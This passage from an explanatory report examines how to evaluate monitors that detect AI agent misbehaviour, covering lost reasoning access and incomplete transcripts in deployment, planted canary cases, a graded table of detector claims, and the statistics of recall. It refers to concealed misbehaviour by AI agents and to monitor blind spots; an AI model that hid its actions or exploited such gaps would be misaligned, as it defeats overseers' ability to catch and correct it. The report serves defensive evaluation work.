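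In a deployment pipeline, the monitor can also have less information than it had in the test. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR study in which access to an agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. A company that tests a monitor with the reasoning and deploys it without the reasoning will probably catch fewer cases. Records can be incomplete too. In the Hugging Face investigation, about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

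The best evidence for this premise comes when the company plants canary cases at the start of the live process and records which cases reach each stage and how long they take. It should plant them in every category of traffic, including categories it believes it has good reason to exempt. Because companies change their pipelines often, Charnock and colleagues recommend that independent evaluators work inside AI companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators.

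### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

Developers often use similar words to make claims of very different strength about detectors. The grading below is a synthesis of the evidence discussed so far, and no standards body has adopted it.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| "Works on this data set" | Recall and false positive rate at a fixed threshold, on labelled cases that nobody used for tuning, with confidence intervals that allow for shared templates | That the labels are right |
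| "Ranks detectors reliably" | The same winner, on a metric chosen in advance and at matched false positive rates, across at least six independently built data sets, including some of a kind that nobody used for tuning | That moving to deployment doesn't hurt the winner much more than its rivals |
| "Keeps its threshold in deployment" | A silent run on deployment traffic with reviewed alerts, plus planted cases scored at the same threshold | That traffic, model and pipeline stay as they were, and that real bad cases score like the planted ones |
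| "Has known recall against real adversaries" | Confirmed real cases found independently of the detector, from a period when it was in operation, with results for each type and stage and an allowance for unknown types | That reviewers recognised the bad cases they saw, and that adversaries haven't changed since |

A ranking of two detectors needs at least six data sets to be significant at the 5% level, even if the same detector wins on all of them. If the two were equally good and each had an even chance of winning on any set, the same one would win on all of five sets 6.25% of the time, and on all of six sets 3.1% of the time. A developer who compares more than two detectors, or whose winner loses on one of the sets, will need more sets. Six synthetic sets would support only a ranking on synthetic data, so the comparison needs some honeypot or real cases before the developer relies on it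 for deployment.

For the threshold claim, the silent run should be long enough to produce about 100 false alarms, which means about 100,000 transcripts if the developer expects a rate of 0.1%. If the alarms were independent, 100 of them in that many transcripts would put the true rate between about 0.08% and 0.12%. They often won't be, because one user with an odd habit can set off dozens, so the developer should also count how many users or projects the alarms came from. Most companies with a working product can collect this evidence. The test also needs planted cases, because a low alert rate could mean that the detector has stopped detecting anything.

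Recall against real adversaries is much harder to establish. Suppose a company finds 50 real cases through random review, and its detector had flagged 45 of them. Recall on cases of this kind is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. If up to 10% of all real cases might be of kinds that the reviewers can't recognise, the range for total recall widens to about 70% to 97%. The company could publish that range with the dates it covers. But if 1 transcript in 10,000 contains the behaviour, reviewers would have to read about 500,000 transcripts to find 50 cases.

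By this grading, Anthropic's published catch rates support the claim that its monitors work on its own synthetic attacks. The agreement between OpenAI's monitors and employee reports is evidence from real use, but only about misbehaviour that someone had already noticed. Neither company has published enough to establish what share of concealed misbehaviour its monitors catch.
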